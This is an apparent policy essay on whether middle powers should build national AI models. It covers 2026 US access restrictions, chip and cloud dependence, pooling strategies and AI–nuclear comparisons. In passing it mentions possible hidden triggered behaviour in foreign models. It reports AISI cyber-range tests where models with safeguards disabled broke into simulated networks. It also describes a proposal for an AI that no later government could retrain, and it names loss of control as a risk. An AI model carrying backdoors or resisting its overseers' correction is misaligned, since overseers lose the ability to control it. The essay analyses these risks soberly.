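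OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview for roughly 20 customers. eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) describes the preview as limited to the United States. The company sent the government a list of proposed customers and received feedback, but the criteria were unclear, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default because it kept the best tools from customers and "global partners who need them". In the second week of July, the company widened the preview to other countries and announced the public launch, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI deschide accesul public la cele mai de vârf modele GPT-5.6*.

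The delay did less damage than the Anthropic suspension because foreign customers lost nothing they already had. But it was harder to contest, since a company can challenge a licence requirement or apply for a licence, while a request leaves a foreign government with little to appeal against.

Britain then had trouble with a more specialised kind of access, the testing of new models before their release. AISI normally does this under voluntary agreements with the developers. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, but it had not seen Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched that model on 1 September. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, though AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

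Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model" in the report, as relayed by ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

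In October, after British lobbying, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI could again test the latest models and was already working on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain had to negotiate for this access even though it has the best-funded institute of its kind and close ties to Washington.

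### Chips, equipment, clouds and updates

A country can also lose access to the chips it needs to run a model. Nvidia designs most AI chips in California, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. American export rules can cover chips made abroad if the manufacturer uses American technology, and the United States has used such rules to restrict China's supply since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including NATO allies such as Poland. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

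A country that began making its own chips would still depend on foreign suppliers for a long time. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and American and Japanese companies dominate several other steps. A factory needs these companies' spare parts and service engineers for as long as it runs. This gives the Netherlands and Japan, both middle powers, leverage over other countries, but their machines contain American parts, which gives the United States influence over their exports too.

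Export controls on chips take effect slowly because machines already in the country keep running, but a cloud operator can stop a service within minutes. Shrivastava (2026), in *Rethinking Sovereign AI as Strategy*, cites a study of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects but accounted for 48 percent of all investment and 56 percent of AI investment, so the average American-operated project involved about four times as much investment as the average of the others. Investment is only a rough guide to computing power. Many centres with local operators also still run on American chips and software.

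American operators must obey American law wherever their machines are. A government can keep its data in a sovereign cloud at home and still depend on an American company to run that cloud. If Washington prohibited the service, the company would have to withdraw, and the government would need its own engineers to take over. This risk is separate from the one created by the American CLOUD Act, which concerns access to data, so a country can have strong protection against foreign searches and still be exposed to a shutdown.

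Countries that use foreign AI chips also depend, less visibly, on the maker's software updates. The chips need drivers (programs that let other software use the hardware) and firmware (code built into the device). The maker regularly fixes faults in both, such as the memory problem that the Apertus team ran into. A customer without updates can keep using the chips, but known security flaws stay unfixed and newer software may eventually not run on them.

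A provider can also change a closed model while customers still have access to it. The safeguard Anthropic added to end the June suspension flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and Anthropic's system passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Talks between an American company and its government thus made the product somewhat less useful to customers worldwide.

### Two countries after a complete cut-off

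Suppose the United States cut two middle powers off from closed models, cloud services, new chips and software updates all at once. This would go far beyond anything it did to its allies in 2026. Both countries use American models in their tax offices and hospitals, and each has a public centre with its own staff and 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. Country A has used its chips to train a 70-billion-parameter model, roughly like Apertus. Country B has neither trained nor downloaded a model. Assume that 5 percent of the remaining chips fail each year and neither country can replace them.

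| Layer | First day | After six months | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Both lose American closed models; A has a partial substitute | B runs a free open-weight model, and A probably does too | Both rely on foreign open-weight releases or train their own |
| Cloud | Both lose services and data on American-run machines | Essential services run elsewhere; data without a backup is still missing | Both have replacements, probably with less capacity |
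| Chips | No loss | About 100 chips have failed | About 580 have failed and the rest are outdated |
| Updates | No loss | Known security flaws remain open | Some new models and tools no longer run |

On the first day, Country A is better off than Country B only where it has prepared. Its tax office, for example, needs software that already works with the national model and staff who have checked the model's answers. If the model runs on an American cloud, Country A loses it too. Country B's services stop or go back to manual work until its engineers have downloaded and tested an open-weight model, which might take days for a simple chatbot and months for a hospital system.

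The number of chips then limits both countries equally. Generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10^11 operations for a 70-billion-parameter model. Chips are much less efficient at this than at training, so the speed assumed here is 4 × 10^13 operations per second, a tenth of that used in the earlier cost estimates. Each chip then produces about 290 tokens per second, and the whole centre about 100 billion a day. That is enough for two million office workers using 50,000 tokens a day each, provided they spread their requests evenly over day and night. If programmers with AI agents use 10 million tokens a day each, it is enough for only 10,000 of them, so both countries would have to ration access.

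After six months Country B may well have the better model, because the best open-weight models are well ahead of the national ones. Country A can use open-weight models too, so its remaining advantage is its engineers, who have trained a large model and know how to keep thousands of chips working together and repair software when the supplier will not help. Country B could have trained such engineers without a national model, by having them run and adapt open-weight ones.

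After three years, much depends on whether companies in China or elsewhere outside US control still publish strong models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the June suspension that nobody should count on this, The Decoder reports. If they have stopped, Country A can train a successor. About 3,500 of its chips still work, so repeating the Apertus run would take around 105 days instead of 90, and public services would have to do without most of those chips during that time. Matching Grok 4's training compute, as estimated by Epoch AI, would take more than eleven years. A national model helps with the first layer in the table, mostly in the early weeks, but barely helps with the other three.

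### Whether the danger will last

Winter-Levy expects restrictions to become more aggressive if AI progress speeds up, because models with stronger cyber and military abilities would give security agencies more reason to limit their distribution. Allied government agencies might negotiate privileged access, while ordinary companies and the public would have none. Events in 2026 give this forecast some support. Between June and September, Washington restricted foreign access at least three times, once by legal order and twice reportedly by request, and the official Politico quoted in September described the practice as a policy.

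These events were arguably less alarming than they looked. Foreign customers waited 18 days for Fable 5 and about two weeks for GPT-5.6, and older models remained available throughout. The June order also looks much more like a domestic dispute than pressure on allies. Officials were worried about the security of American government systems and annoyed that Anthropic had refused to delay its release. American customers also lost access. President Trump had ordered a voluntary testing scheme earlier that month, deliberately avoiding licences.

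Commercial interests also favoured a quick end to the interruption. American companies want foreign customers, and every interruption gives those customers a reason to try a Chinese model. Stamos said that if the administration wanted to beat China, the order was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". An official told Axios that Trump did not want to hurt the industry.

These points make a long and complete cut-off of an ally unlikely for now. They offer much less reassurance about short cut-offs, because losing a model for 18 days can harm a hospital even if the dispute has nothing to do with it. Sellers' commercial reasons to avoid cut-offs could also weaken. In June, foreign customers could switch to models that were nearly as good, so American sellers risked losing them permanently. If one company's model were far ahead of every alternative, customers would have to wait for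 access to be restored, and the security argument for withholding the model would be stronger.

Future restrictions may also be less visible. Anthropic's promise of expanded early access gives officials more opportunity to object before a launch, as they did with GPT-5.6. Withholding an unreleased model does not shut down software that hospitals already use, so it will probably provoke less protest abroad than the June order did, even if the delay lasts longer.

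## Whether an own model brings strategic advantage

Supporters hope that a national model will strengthen the government's position in negotiations, improve the armed forces and make the country richer, as well as provide a few weeks' protection after a cut-off. Each of these benefits depends on different conditions, so a model can be useful for one purpose and worthless for the others.

### Four kinds of advantage

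Assured supply means a country can keep using AI of a certain quality whatever foreign governments and companies do. Having its own model helps assure supply only if the country controls the chips that run the model and could not have stored a better open-weight model instead.

The essay *Against Comparative Advantage*, by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, gives reasons to be wary of relying on stored copies. Open releases may stop; the latest two models in Alibaba's Qwen series are closed. A Chinese model could also contain hidden behaviour that someone triggers later, and researchers cannot yet reliably rule this out. Licences can also be an obstacle, because some restrict how a model is used. Meta's licence for Llama, for example, prohibits most military uses (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*).

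Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms than the other side would otherwise offer. It comes either from having something the other side needs or from being able to manage without what it sells. A national model mainly helps with managing without. Let F be the value to a country of the best foreign model, O the value of the best open-weight model and N the value of its own. The loss from a cut-off is then:

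Without a national model: F − O

With a national model: F − (the larger of N and O)

The national model makes a difference only if N is greater than O. India's Sarvam 105B scored far below the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, so for general use it would not have reduced the loss. The answer could be different for Romansh, or for secret work where a ministry refuses to use a Chinese model, because O is much lower in those cases.

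The military argument for a country having its own model is that a foreign supplier may refuse service during a war. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes the Ukrainian sea drones that washed ashore in 2022 on their way to Russian warships. They had lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service in the area. But having its own model removes only one such dependence, and the paper stresses that AI built at home still needs foreign chips and cloud services. The data centres that run the model also have to survive the war. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. An adversary can also download open-weight models, so a country's own model gives its army an edge only if it is better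 than those at some military task.

A country can gain economically by selling a model or by using one. Selling is difficult if a free model is better. Leicht (2026) says in *The Moonshot* that even companies near the frontier struggle, and notes that xAI now rents out computing power to Anthropic. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and writes mainly about what AI means for middle powers.

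A country can use AI without having its own model. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, argues that companies selling a general-purpose technology often capture only a small part of the value it creates. The rest goes to the owners of things that make the technology useful, such as factories, expertise and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. Abecassis and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect a few winners to take most of the market, because training a model is expensive and serving each additional customer costs little. If they are right, buyers will pay high prices, but having a lagging model will not make a country one of the winners.

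The economic value of a few months' lead may depend on how quickly research reaches production. Leicht said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that a short research lead hardly matters while a new product takes 24 months to reach the production line. If automated factories shortened that time, early results would feed into the next round of research and the leader's advantage could compound.

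### A model of AI power without data

Clancy and Naugle try to put many of these relationships into one diagram. They use system dynamics, a method that represents a system as quantities that raise or lower one another, often in loops and after delays. Their smallest unit is a cabinet of AI chips, with its needs for electricity and water. Cabinets add up to data centres, which add up to a country's total compute. In one loop, growth in AI creates a shortage of chips or water, which prompts investment, and the new capacity later allows more growth. A hostile state can interfere at many points, for example by attacking the power supply.

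Their simplest measure of sovereignty is a fraction:

Sovereignty = compute the country controls ÷ all compute available to it

National power depends on total compute, including foreign compute. Suppose a country owns 2 units and rents 8 from American companies. Its power is 10, and its sovereignty, the share of compute it owns, is 0.2. If it cancels the rentals, its sovereignty rises to 1 but its power falls to 2. A country can therefore become more sovereign and weaker at the same time, which governments rarely acknowledge in their national strategies.

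The paper cannot show whether having its own model gives a country an advantage, because Clancy and Naugle assume from the start that total compute determines national power. They estimate none of the relationships from data, and they leave a simulation that could test their assumed S-shaped growth curves for later work. They also count frontier models as part of national power, by analogy with generations of combat aircraft. The analogy seems doubtful, because a country can copy one good model onto every machine it has but cannot copy a fighter jet that way. The paper's diagram is a reasonable checklist of what a programme needs, but it gives no grounds for a forecast.

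### The four worlds of the Carnegie matrix

The value of every strategy depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at Carnegie describe four possible worlds, based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the frontier premium. The frontier premium is the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheap or openly available ones (F − O in the notation above).

Winter-Levy defines Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large premium. The table matches the other three worlds to the remaining combinations based on their names. He considers chokepoints valuable in almost every future. The other ratings are inferences from the two variables.

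| World | Progress | Premium | National model | Chokepoint | Fast adoption | Guaranteed access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Low | Best | Medium | High, but hard to get |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Medium if countries pool | High | Medium | Best |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Low | Medium | Best | Low |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Medium for special uses | Medium | Best | Low |

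In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. The leaders have learned to block distillation and keep their research secret, and American export controls help preserve the lead in chips. Washington then has the motive and the means to keep the best models for itself. Access is worth more than in any other world, but nobody has to grant it. The best asset for other countries is therefore a product that AI developers need and cannot get elsewhere, such as ASML's chip-printing machines. A national model falls behind faster than in any other world and serves only as an emergency reserve.

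Tiered Access has the same large premium, but the best models change slowly. Governments have time to negotiate, and a contract for a particular model stays useful for longer, so guaranteed access is most valuable here. A well-funded latecomer also has its best chance of catching up, although one country alone would probably still find the gap too expensive to close.

When the premium is small, countries gain most by putting AI to work quickly. In Transform or Die, cheap models improve so fast that companies and ministries must keep reorganising around them, and a national model is out of date within months. In Adopt for Advantage, change is slower, and a country could train a model for a neglected language and use it for years. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends adoption to the UK and Canada because near-frontier models are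 good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses. It makes an exception for some military uses, in which milliseconds may count. That advice holds only while the premium stays small. *The Race Worth Winning*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, also favours adoption, but of frontier AI, which a country must first secure access to.

For most work, 2026 looks closest to Transform or Die, since progress is fast and free models are only months behind. Cyber security is already more like Chokepoint World, because the lag is longer and the US government has restricted the strongest models. A country should not count on the small premium lasting, because the speed of progress and the lag of free models are connected. Winter-Levy notes that spending heavily on compute may both speed up progress and help the leader pull away. Even if free models stay four months behind, they will trail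 by more in capability if progress speeds up.

A national general-purpose model is not the best choice in any of the four worlds. It is most likely to succeed when AI progress is slow, and little about 2026 suggests slow progress.

### Specialise, align, share or hedge

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four approaches, none of which involves matching the superpowers:

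- Specialise: concentrate investment on one or two parts of the supply chain until others cannot do without them, then trade that position for long-term access. Governments need powers to block foreign takeovers, and Chatham House regards the sale of DeepMind as a major strategic loss for Britain. Nobody knows which company will be the ASML of the 2030s, so this is also a gamble.

- Align: commit to one superpower in return for access, security and lower costs. The UAE did this when it became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre project. A country that aligns has little room to move if its patron's priorities change.

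- Share: buy computing power, fund research and negotiate together with other countries. The European Union has gone furthest, but its members still depend overwhelmingly on American clouds and frontier models.

- Hedge: combine several foreign suppliers with domestic systems for the most sensitive work, as Japan does. This takes skilled staff and strict purchasing rules, and may make every supplier's government suspicious.

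Chatham House published this in February 2026, and later events have made alignment look riskier. The June suspension affected close allies along with everyone else. Leicht gave 80,000 Hours another example, the UK-US technology deal, which was supposed to include data centres. The American side brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI backed away from its part, citing copyright and energy prices.

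Specialisation does best in the Carnegie matrix, but only if a government can use its chokepoint. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that a country has leverage only if it can endure American retaliation, both in AI and in unrelated areas such as trade or defence. Few middle powers can. This test may be too strict, since a threat can work without being carried out and a supplier can bargain quietly over small things. But the argument does count against any plan that requires the Netherlands to confront the United States alone.

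Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes small alliances, such as one between India, France and Japan, that could credibly threaten to switch to open-weight models or other chip designs. The threat is more credible when the premium is small, but the allies also need the threat least in that case.

### Data centres in return for access

Forethought advises middle powers against developing frontier models and suggests hosting data centres for American AI companies instead. The host would ask for the same commercial terms as American customers get and comparable access for its armed forces. Forethought also recommends buying shares in AI companies and adopting their products widely, so that the companies would lose more by cutting a country off.

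In the second stage of its plan, if the United States were about to become dominant through superintelligence, middle powers would demand that Washington build the system to refuse to help subjugate them. Forethought admits this would be hard. The restriction would hold only if no later American government could retrain or replace the system, which means permanently handing over some political and military power to AI. A superpower seems unlikely to agree to that, and outsiders seem unlikely to be able to verify it.

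Leicht has worked out the data-centre deal in more detail. He told 80,000 Hours that a country able to provide a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years could probably get a promise of access parity, meaning that any model on sale to American customers would also be on sale in the host country. He prefers contracts with companies to treaties with Washington because the companies want to spread their political risks and, once they have invested abroad, have a reason to lobby for exemptions.

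The main thing a host country can offer is speed. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the finances of data centres and found that the time it takes to get electricity matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. A one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American centre more than $500 million over its life. If the loss grows in proportion, a gigawatt centre would lose more than $5 billion. European governments do not have a reputation for moving quickly on such projects. The EU announced its programme of AI "gigafactories", very large public-private computing centres, in February 2025 and opened the tender 17 months later.

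Leicht told 80,000 Hours on 19 June that the June suspension would not have broken a parity deal, since Americans had lost Fable 5 as well (Reed, 2026). American organisations later regained Mythos 5 before foreign partners did. Commercial parity would have covered Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, which mattered more for cyber defence. Leicht accepts that access to restricted models would require more, including security standards that Washington would largely write. No contract can override an export control, so in practice a host gets a company's help in arguing against one.

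There is also no working example yet. Chatham House thinks the UAE won substantial concessions, but Leicht believes the country was in no position to ask for much beyond the chips. Leicht also believes that talks over a similar project in Norway came too early to include guaranteed access.

Caffarra (2026) rejects the whole approach in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. She objects to giving American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in the hope of access, and expects that tying European industry to their models will deepen Europe's dependence. Her objection is strongest where a deal includes industrial data, because a country cannot take that data back. A data centre stays in the country, though its American operator could still switch it off.

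### The case for building anyway

In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. The country had almost no iron ore, capital was scarce, and the world's most efficient producer, Nippon Steel, was in neighbouring Japan. The US Export-Import Bank then refused a loan for the planned steelmaker, POSCO. The government went ahead. By 1981 the World Bank was describing POSCO as the world's most efficient steel producer, and by 1985 its costs were below Nippon Steel's.

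*Against Comparative Advantage* uses this history to argue that countries can create strengths they do not yet have. It says middle powers should still try to get American frontier models, but each should also fund a state-backed laboratory with support from domestic companies. The laboratories would improve on the best open-weight models without trying to reach the frontier. These improved models would give governments a better fallback, which would strengthen them in negotiations and limit what American companies could charge. In the earlier formula, the plan is to make N greater than O.

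The analogy has several weaknesses. Steelmaking changed slowly enough that a mill planned in 1969 could be competitive in 1981, but a model planned today will face competitors several generations newer by the time it is finished. POSCO could also win customers by making the same steel more cheaply, while a national model has to compete with models that are free to download. South Korea had to import ore, which many countries were willing to sell. AI chips come mostly from American designers, whose government might not want to supply a rival. POSCO is also only one success, and judging the policy requires knowing how many similar bets failed.

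The analogy fits the laboratory better than the model, because engineers keep their skills when a model becomes obsolete, just as POSCO's engineers did when the company replaced a furnace. DeepSeek showed that a company with less money than the leaders can get close to them. But engineers' skills fade unless they keep training competitive models, so the government would have to pay for each new generation of models as long as the frontier keeps advancing.

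Leicht doubts that staying slightly behind is a sensible goal. A laboratory that works independently and is four months late spends almost as much as the leaders but never has the best product to sell. One that saves money by distilling the leaders' models depends on continued access to them. If a few months' lead gives the United States a compounding advantage, a model four months behind does not help. Leicht's argument is convincing about general economic competition, but it leaves out a narrower benefit. If open releases stopped, a fallback four months behind would still be much better than none.

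*The Moonshot* therefore argues for a far larger effort, undertaken jointly because no single country could afford it. If frontier AI gives its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and if no ally can rely on the United States, then a country needs frontier AI of its own at almost any price. Leicht calls lesser efforts "sovereignty theatre". The conclusion follows from the premises, but he says he still disputes them. He prefers cooperation with the United States and expects that no government will try the joint project.

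### What a joint laboratory would cost

The economic argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it afterwards. If n countries split a laboratory's annual cost equally, each pays 1/n of it and gets the same model, though the cost of running the model still grows with the number of users. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that only a multinational partnership can give middle powers both frontier models and sovereignty at a bearable cost. Their comparison is somewhat biased towards the partnership, because they compare a successful partnership with the current performance of national champions.

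They project the cost of a leading training run from $480 million in 2025, the estimate for Grok 4 on hardware the company owned, and multiply it by 2.4 each year. The cost of a leading computing cluster starts at $3 billion and grows by a factor of 1.9:

Training run in 2028: $0.48 billion × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion

Cluster in 2028: $3 billion × 1.9³ ≈ $20.6 billion

These figures may be too low. Abecassis and colleagues mention that Anthropic's chief executive expected single runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times their own projection for that year.

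Leicht estimates that a whole company that keeps up with the leaders, including its experiments, would cost about $500 billion over four years and need some 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class. On the projections of Abecassis and colleagues, building a new leading cluster every year from 2025 to 2028 would cost only about $40 billion. Both estimates are rough, but the leaders' budgets suggest that the real cost is closer to Leicht's. His $125 billion a year is about a sixth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026, and they use much of that to serve customers. It is also close to peak annual spending on the Manhattan Project, which would be about $122 billion today as the same share of American GDP, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*

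Rich democracies could afford this together, but their finance ministries might not agree to pay. A tenth of the bill would be $12.5 billion a year, many times the size of Britain's entire Sovereign AI Fund. Leicht expects a six-month delay in starting the project to raise the price by at least $100 billion, because chips become scarcer and the leaders move further ahead.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends a more modest collective effort, focused on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. China is already strong in this area and accounted for 54 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, so the coalition would compete on security and legal control instead of price. Members would share large training runs and computing centres but build their own applications. Brookings still expects this to cost several hundred billion dollars,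 while the available European and national funds amount to tens of billions.

Part of its answer is to use public purchasing power. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, compared with up to €10 billion of public money for the gigafactories. If governments committed to buying the coalition's products, companies could borrow against those orders, as Airbus did with its launch orders. The idea is attractive because it needs less new money, but a hospital would still lose out if it had to buy a worse product.

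### Who would control it and where it would run

A jointly owned model replaces dependence on Washington with dependence on partners, so the ownership rules determine how much sovereignty each member gets. Brookings suggests that members receive access in proportion to their contributions, that a supermajority approve major spending and that professionals make the technical decisions. Leicht would have each government pay its full, non-refundable share on the first day into a laboratory that works like a private AI company. Each government would deal with the laboratory only through one technically competent envoy. This would protect the laboratory from political interference but leave parliaments with little influence over an enormous sum.

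Abecassis and colleagues do not settle whether members would receive licences, use the model through a central operator or publish it openly. This is probably the most important clause for assured supply. If every member holds a copy of the weights, no member can cut off another, but a thief only needs to break into the least secure one. If one operator runs the model, the host country could interrupt the service in a crisis. Abecassis and colleagues think members with different interests would find it harder than a single state to decide to withhold a model. This is plausible, but it offers no protection against a host that acts alone.

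They propose a few core sites, with other work spread across members' data centres, and want to avoid foreign-owned computers as far as possible. Leicht mentions Australia, Canada and Norway as possible hosts. The sites do not yet exist at the necessary scale. The EU's tender covers up to seven gigafactories with around 100,000 chips each. Even all seven together would have less than a quarter of Leicht's 3 million chips, and Brookings does not expect the first to operate until about mid-2028.

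Staff may be easier to find. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left long ago for American companies, so it shows how many researchers a joint laboratory could invite but is little guide to how many would come.

### Whether the United States would allow it

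The laboratory would need American chips and, at least at first, American AI agents to write its software. The US government could withhold both, or offer one member a generous deal to leave. Leicht therefore doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. That smaller group would lack the Japanese and Korean suppliers whose memory chips and materials give a larger coalition much of its leverage.

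Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that would bar members of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, from "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. The main target appears to be a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover an independent coalition of allies.

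Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to cut off the supply of chipmaking equipment until Washington allows the sale of AI chips. The blogger guywj argues in *The Future's Not Set* that the coalition could use the same leverage to demand access to frontier models directly and save the $500 billion. If the coalition fell apart, it would not yet have spent the money. One advantage of Leicht's plan is that chips keep working after delivery, while access to a model needs continued consent. But it makes sense to try the cheaper plan first, because it tests the same coalition before the money is spent.

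### What governments have done so far

The steps taken so far are much smaller than either plan. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative to attract public and private money, with the backing of 30 leading researchers. *Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), proposes extending such cooperation to other middle powers. Partners would pay for time on the EU's gigafactories and open their own computing centres in return, and joint research would look for cheaper alternatives to current methods. If those alternatives worked, the cost estimates above would be far too high, but no government can count on a breakthrough.

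Canada and Germany have formed an AI alliance, and the Canadian developer Cohere bought the German company Aleph Alpha in 2026. These links pool some talent and customers, but they do not create a jointly governed frontier laboratory.

Brookings would start with Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that develops models for robots and industry. A few governments and companies would fund a first joint product and commit to buying it. Brookings cites Gaia-X, a European cloud project, as a warning because it spent years on standards without anyone being responsible for a product. Noetra at least has a product and an owner, but its planned cluster uses about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and its main robotics model is planned for around fiscal year 2030.

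## How far powerful AI resembles nuclear weapons

Leicht argues for a $500 billion joint laboratory on the premise that frontier AI could give its owner a decisive military advantage. People who take that possibility seriously often compare AI with nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) find this comparison more useful than the usual ones with electricity or the printing press, because AI could become central to national power and could also cause mass destruction. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, agrees that AI could be dangerous but doubts that it would undo the effects of nuclear weapons (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*).

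AI might cause harm on a nuclear scale through cyberattacks or biological weapons, by weakening nuclear deterrence, or by escaping human control. Researchers have collected a good deal of data on cyberattacks and a little on biological weapons. The claims about deterrence and loss of control are mostly inference and conjecture.

### Cyberattacks

AISI measures hacking skill on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. The table combines AISI's results from April and May 2026 with those from 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). The exact number of runs on Zero Energy comes from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

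| Reported | Simulated network | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
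| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Zero Energy has much stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI built Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

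The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, some Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models access to internal systems from the start. Most companies also rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy does not include. But AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and it thinks better tools and larger budgets could improve the results. It therefore calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of the models' skill, but not of their chances against a company with a good security team.

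How well these skills carry over to real networks has to be inferred. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British networks on their own.

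Attackers already use AI, but a cyberattack that kills as many people as a nuclear bomb remains hypothetical. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) describes apparently AI-assisted attacks that autumn on Canada's foreign ministry, the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. They interrupted services, but Canada's export-permit system was back within days and British benefit payments continued as normal. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, it says the attackers exploited known weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked, but could work faster, more persistently and more cheaply.

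### Biological weapons

The best direct evidence on whether AI helps novices make biological weapons is a randomised trial with 153 participants, which the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026. Half the participants could use AI models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. They worked in a laboratory on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

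This result is mildly reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025. But only four or five people in each group completed the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. It also did not test the much stronger models of 2026, or trained biologists, who can already do the laboratory work and might benefit more from advice on difficult steps.

Developers' own assessments are more worrying but less informative. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI began to apply stricter safeguards to their newest models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Neither company had shown that its model gave such help. Each was also judging its own product, and the decisions are better evidence of the companies' caution than of the size of the danger.

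Because these barriers are falling, Fearon concludes that biological weapons in the hands of individuals and small groups are a greater danger than a war between AI-armed states. States have reasons to hold back, because rivals can retaliate and a disease may spread to the attacker's own population. But if AI let anyone design and release a deadly pathogen, he expects that more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He also hopes that AI would be good at designing vaccines, but defenders would be at a disadvantage because a government would have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine after the disease had started to spread.

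### Nuclear deterrence

Two countries are in a state of mutual assured destruction if each can destroy the other's cities even after suffering a surprise attack. The forces that survive the first attack, such as submarines at sea, are called a second-strike capability. A rational government attacks only if:

Gain from attacking > probability of retaliation × damage from retaliation

If retaliation would destroy ten cities, even a 5 percent chance of it means an expected loss of half a city, and few political aims are worth that. A small arsenal can therefore be enough to deter an attack. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have needed a powerful ally.

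AI could undermine this arrangement by bringing the probability of retaliation close to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it might make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, or that it might locate mobile missile launchers on land. It might also improve missile defences enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. A cyberattack on the opponent's command system could block the order to retaliate. These possibilities are conjecture, and nobody can test them properly before a war.

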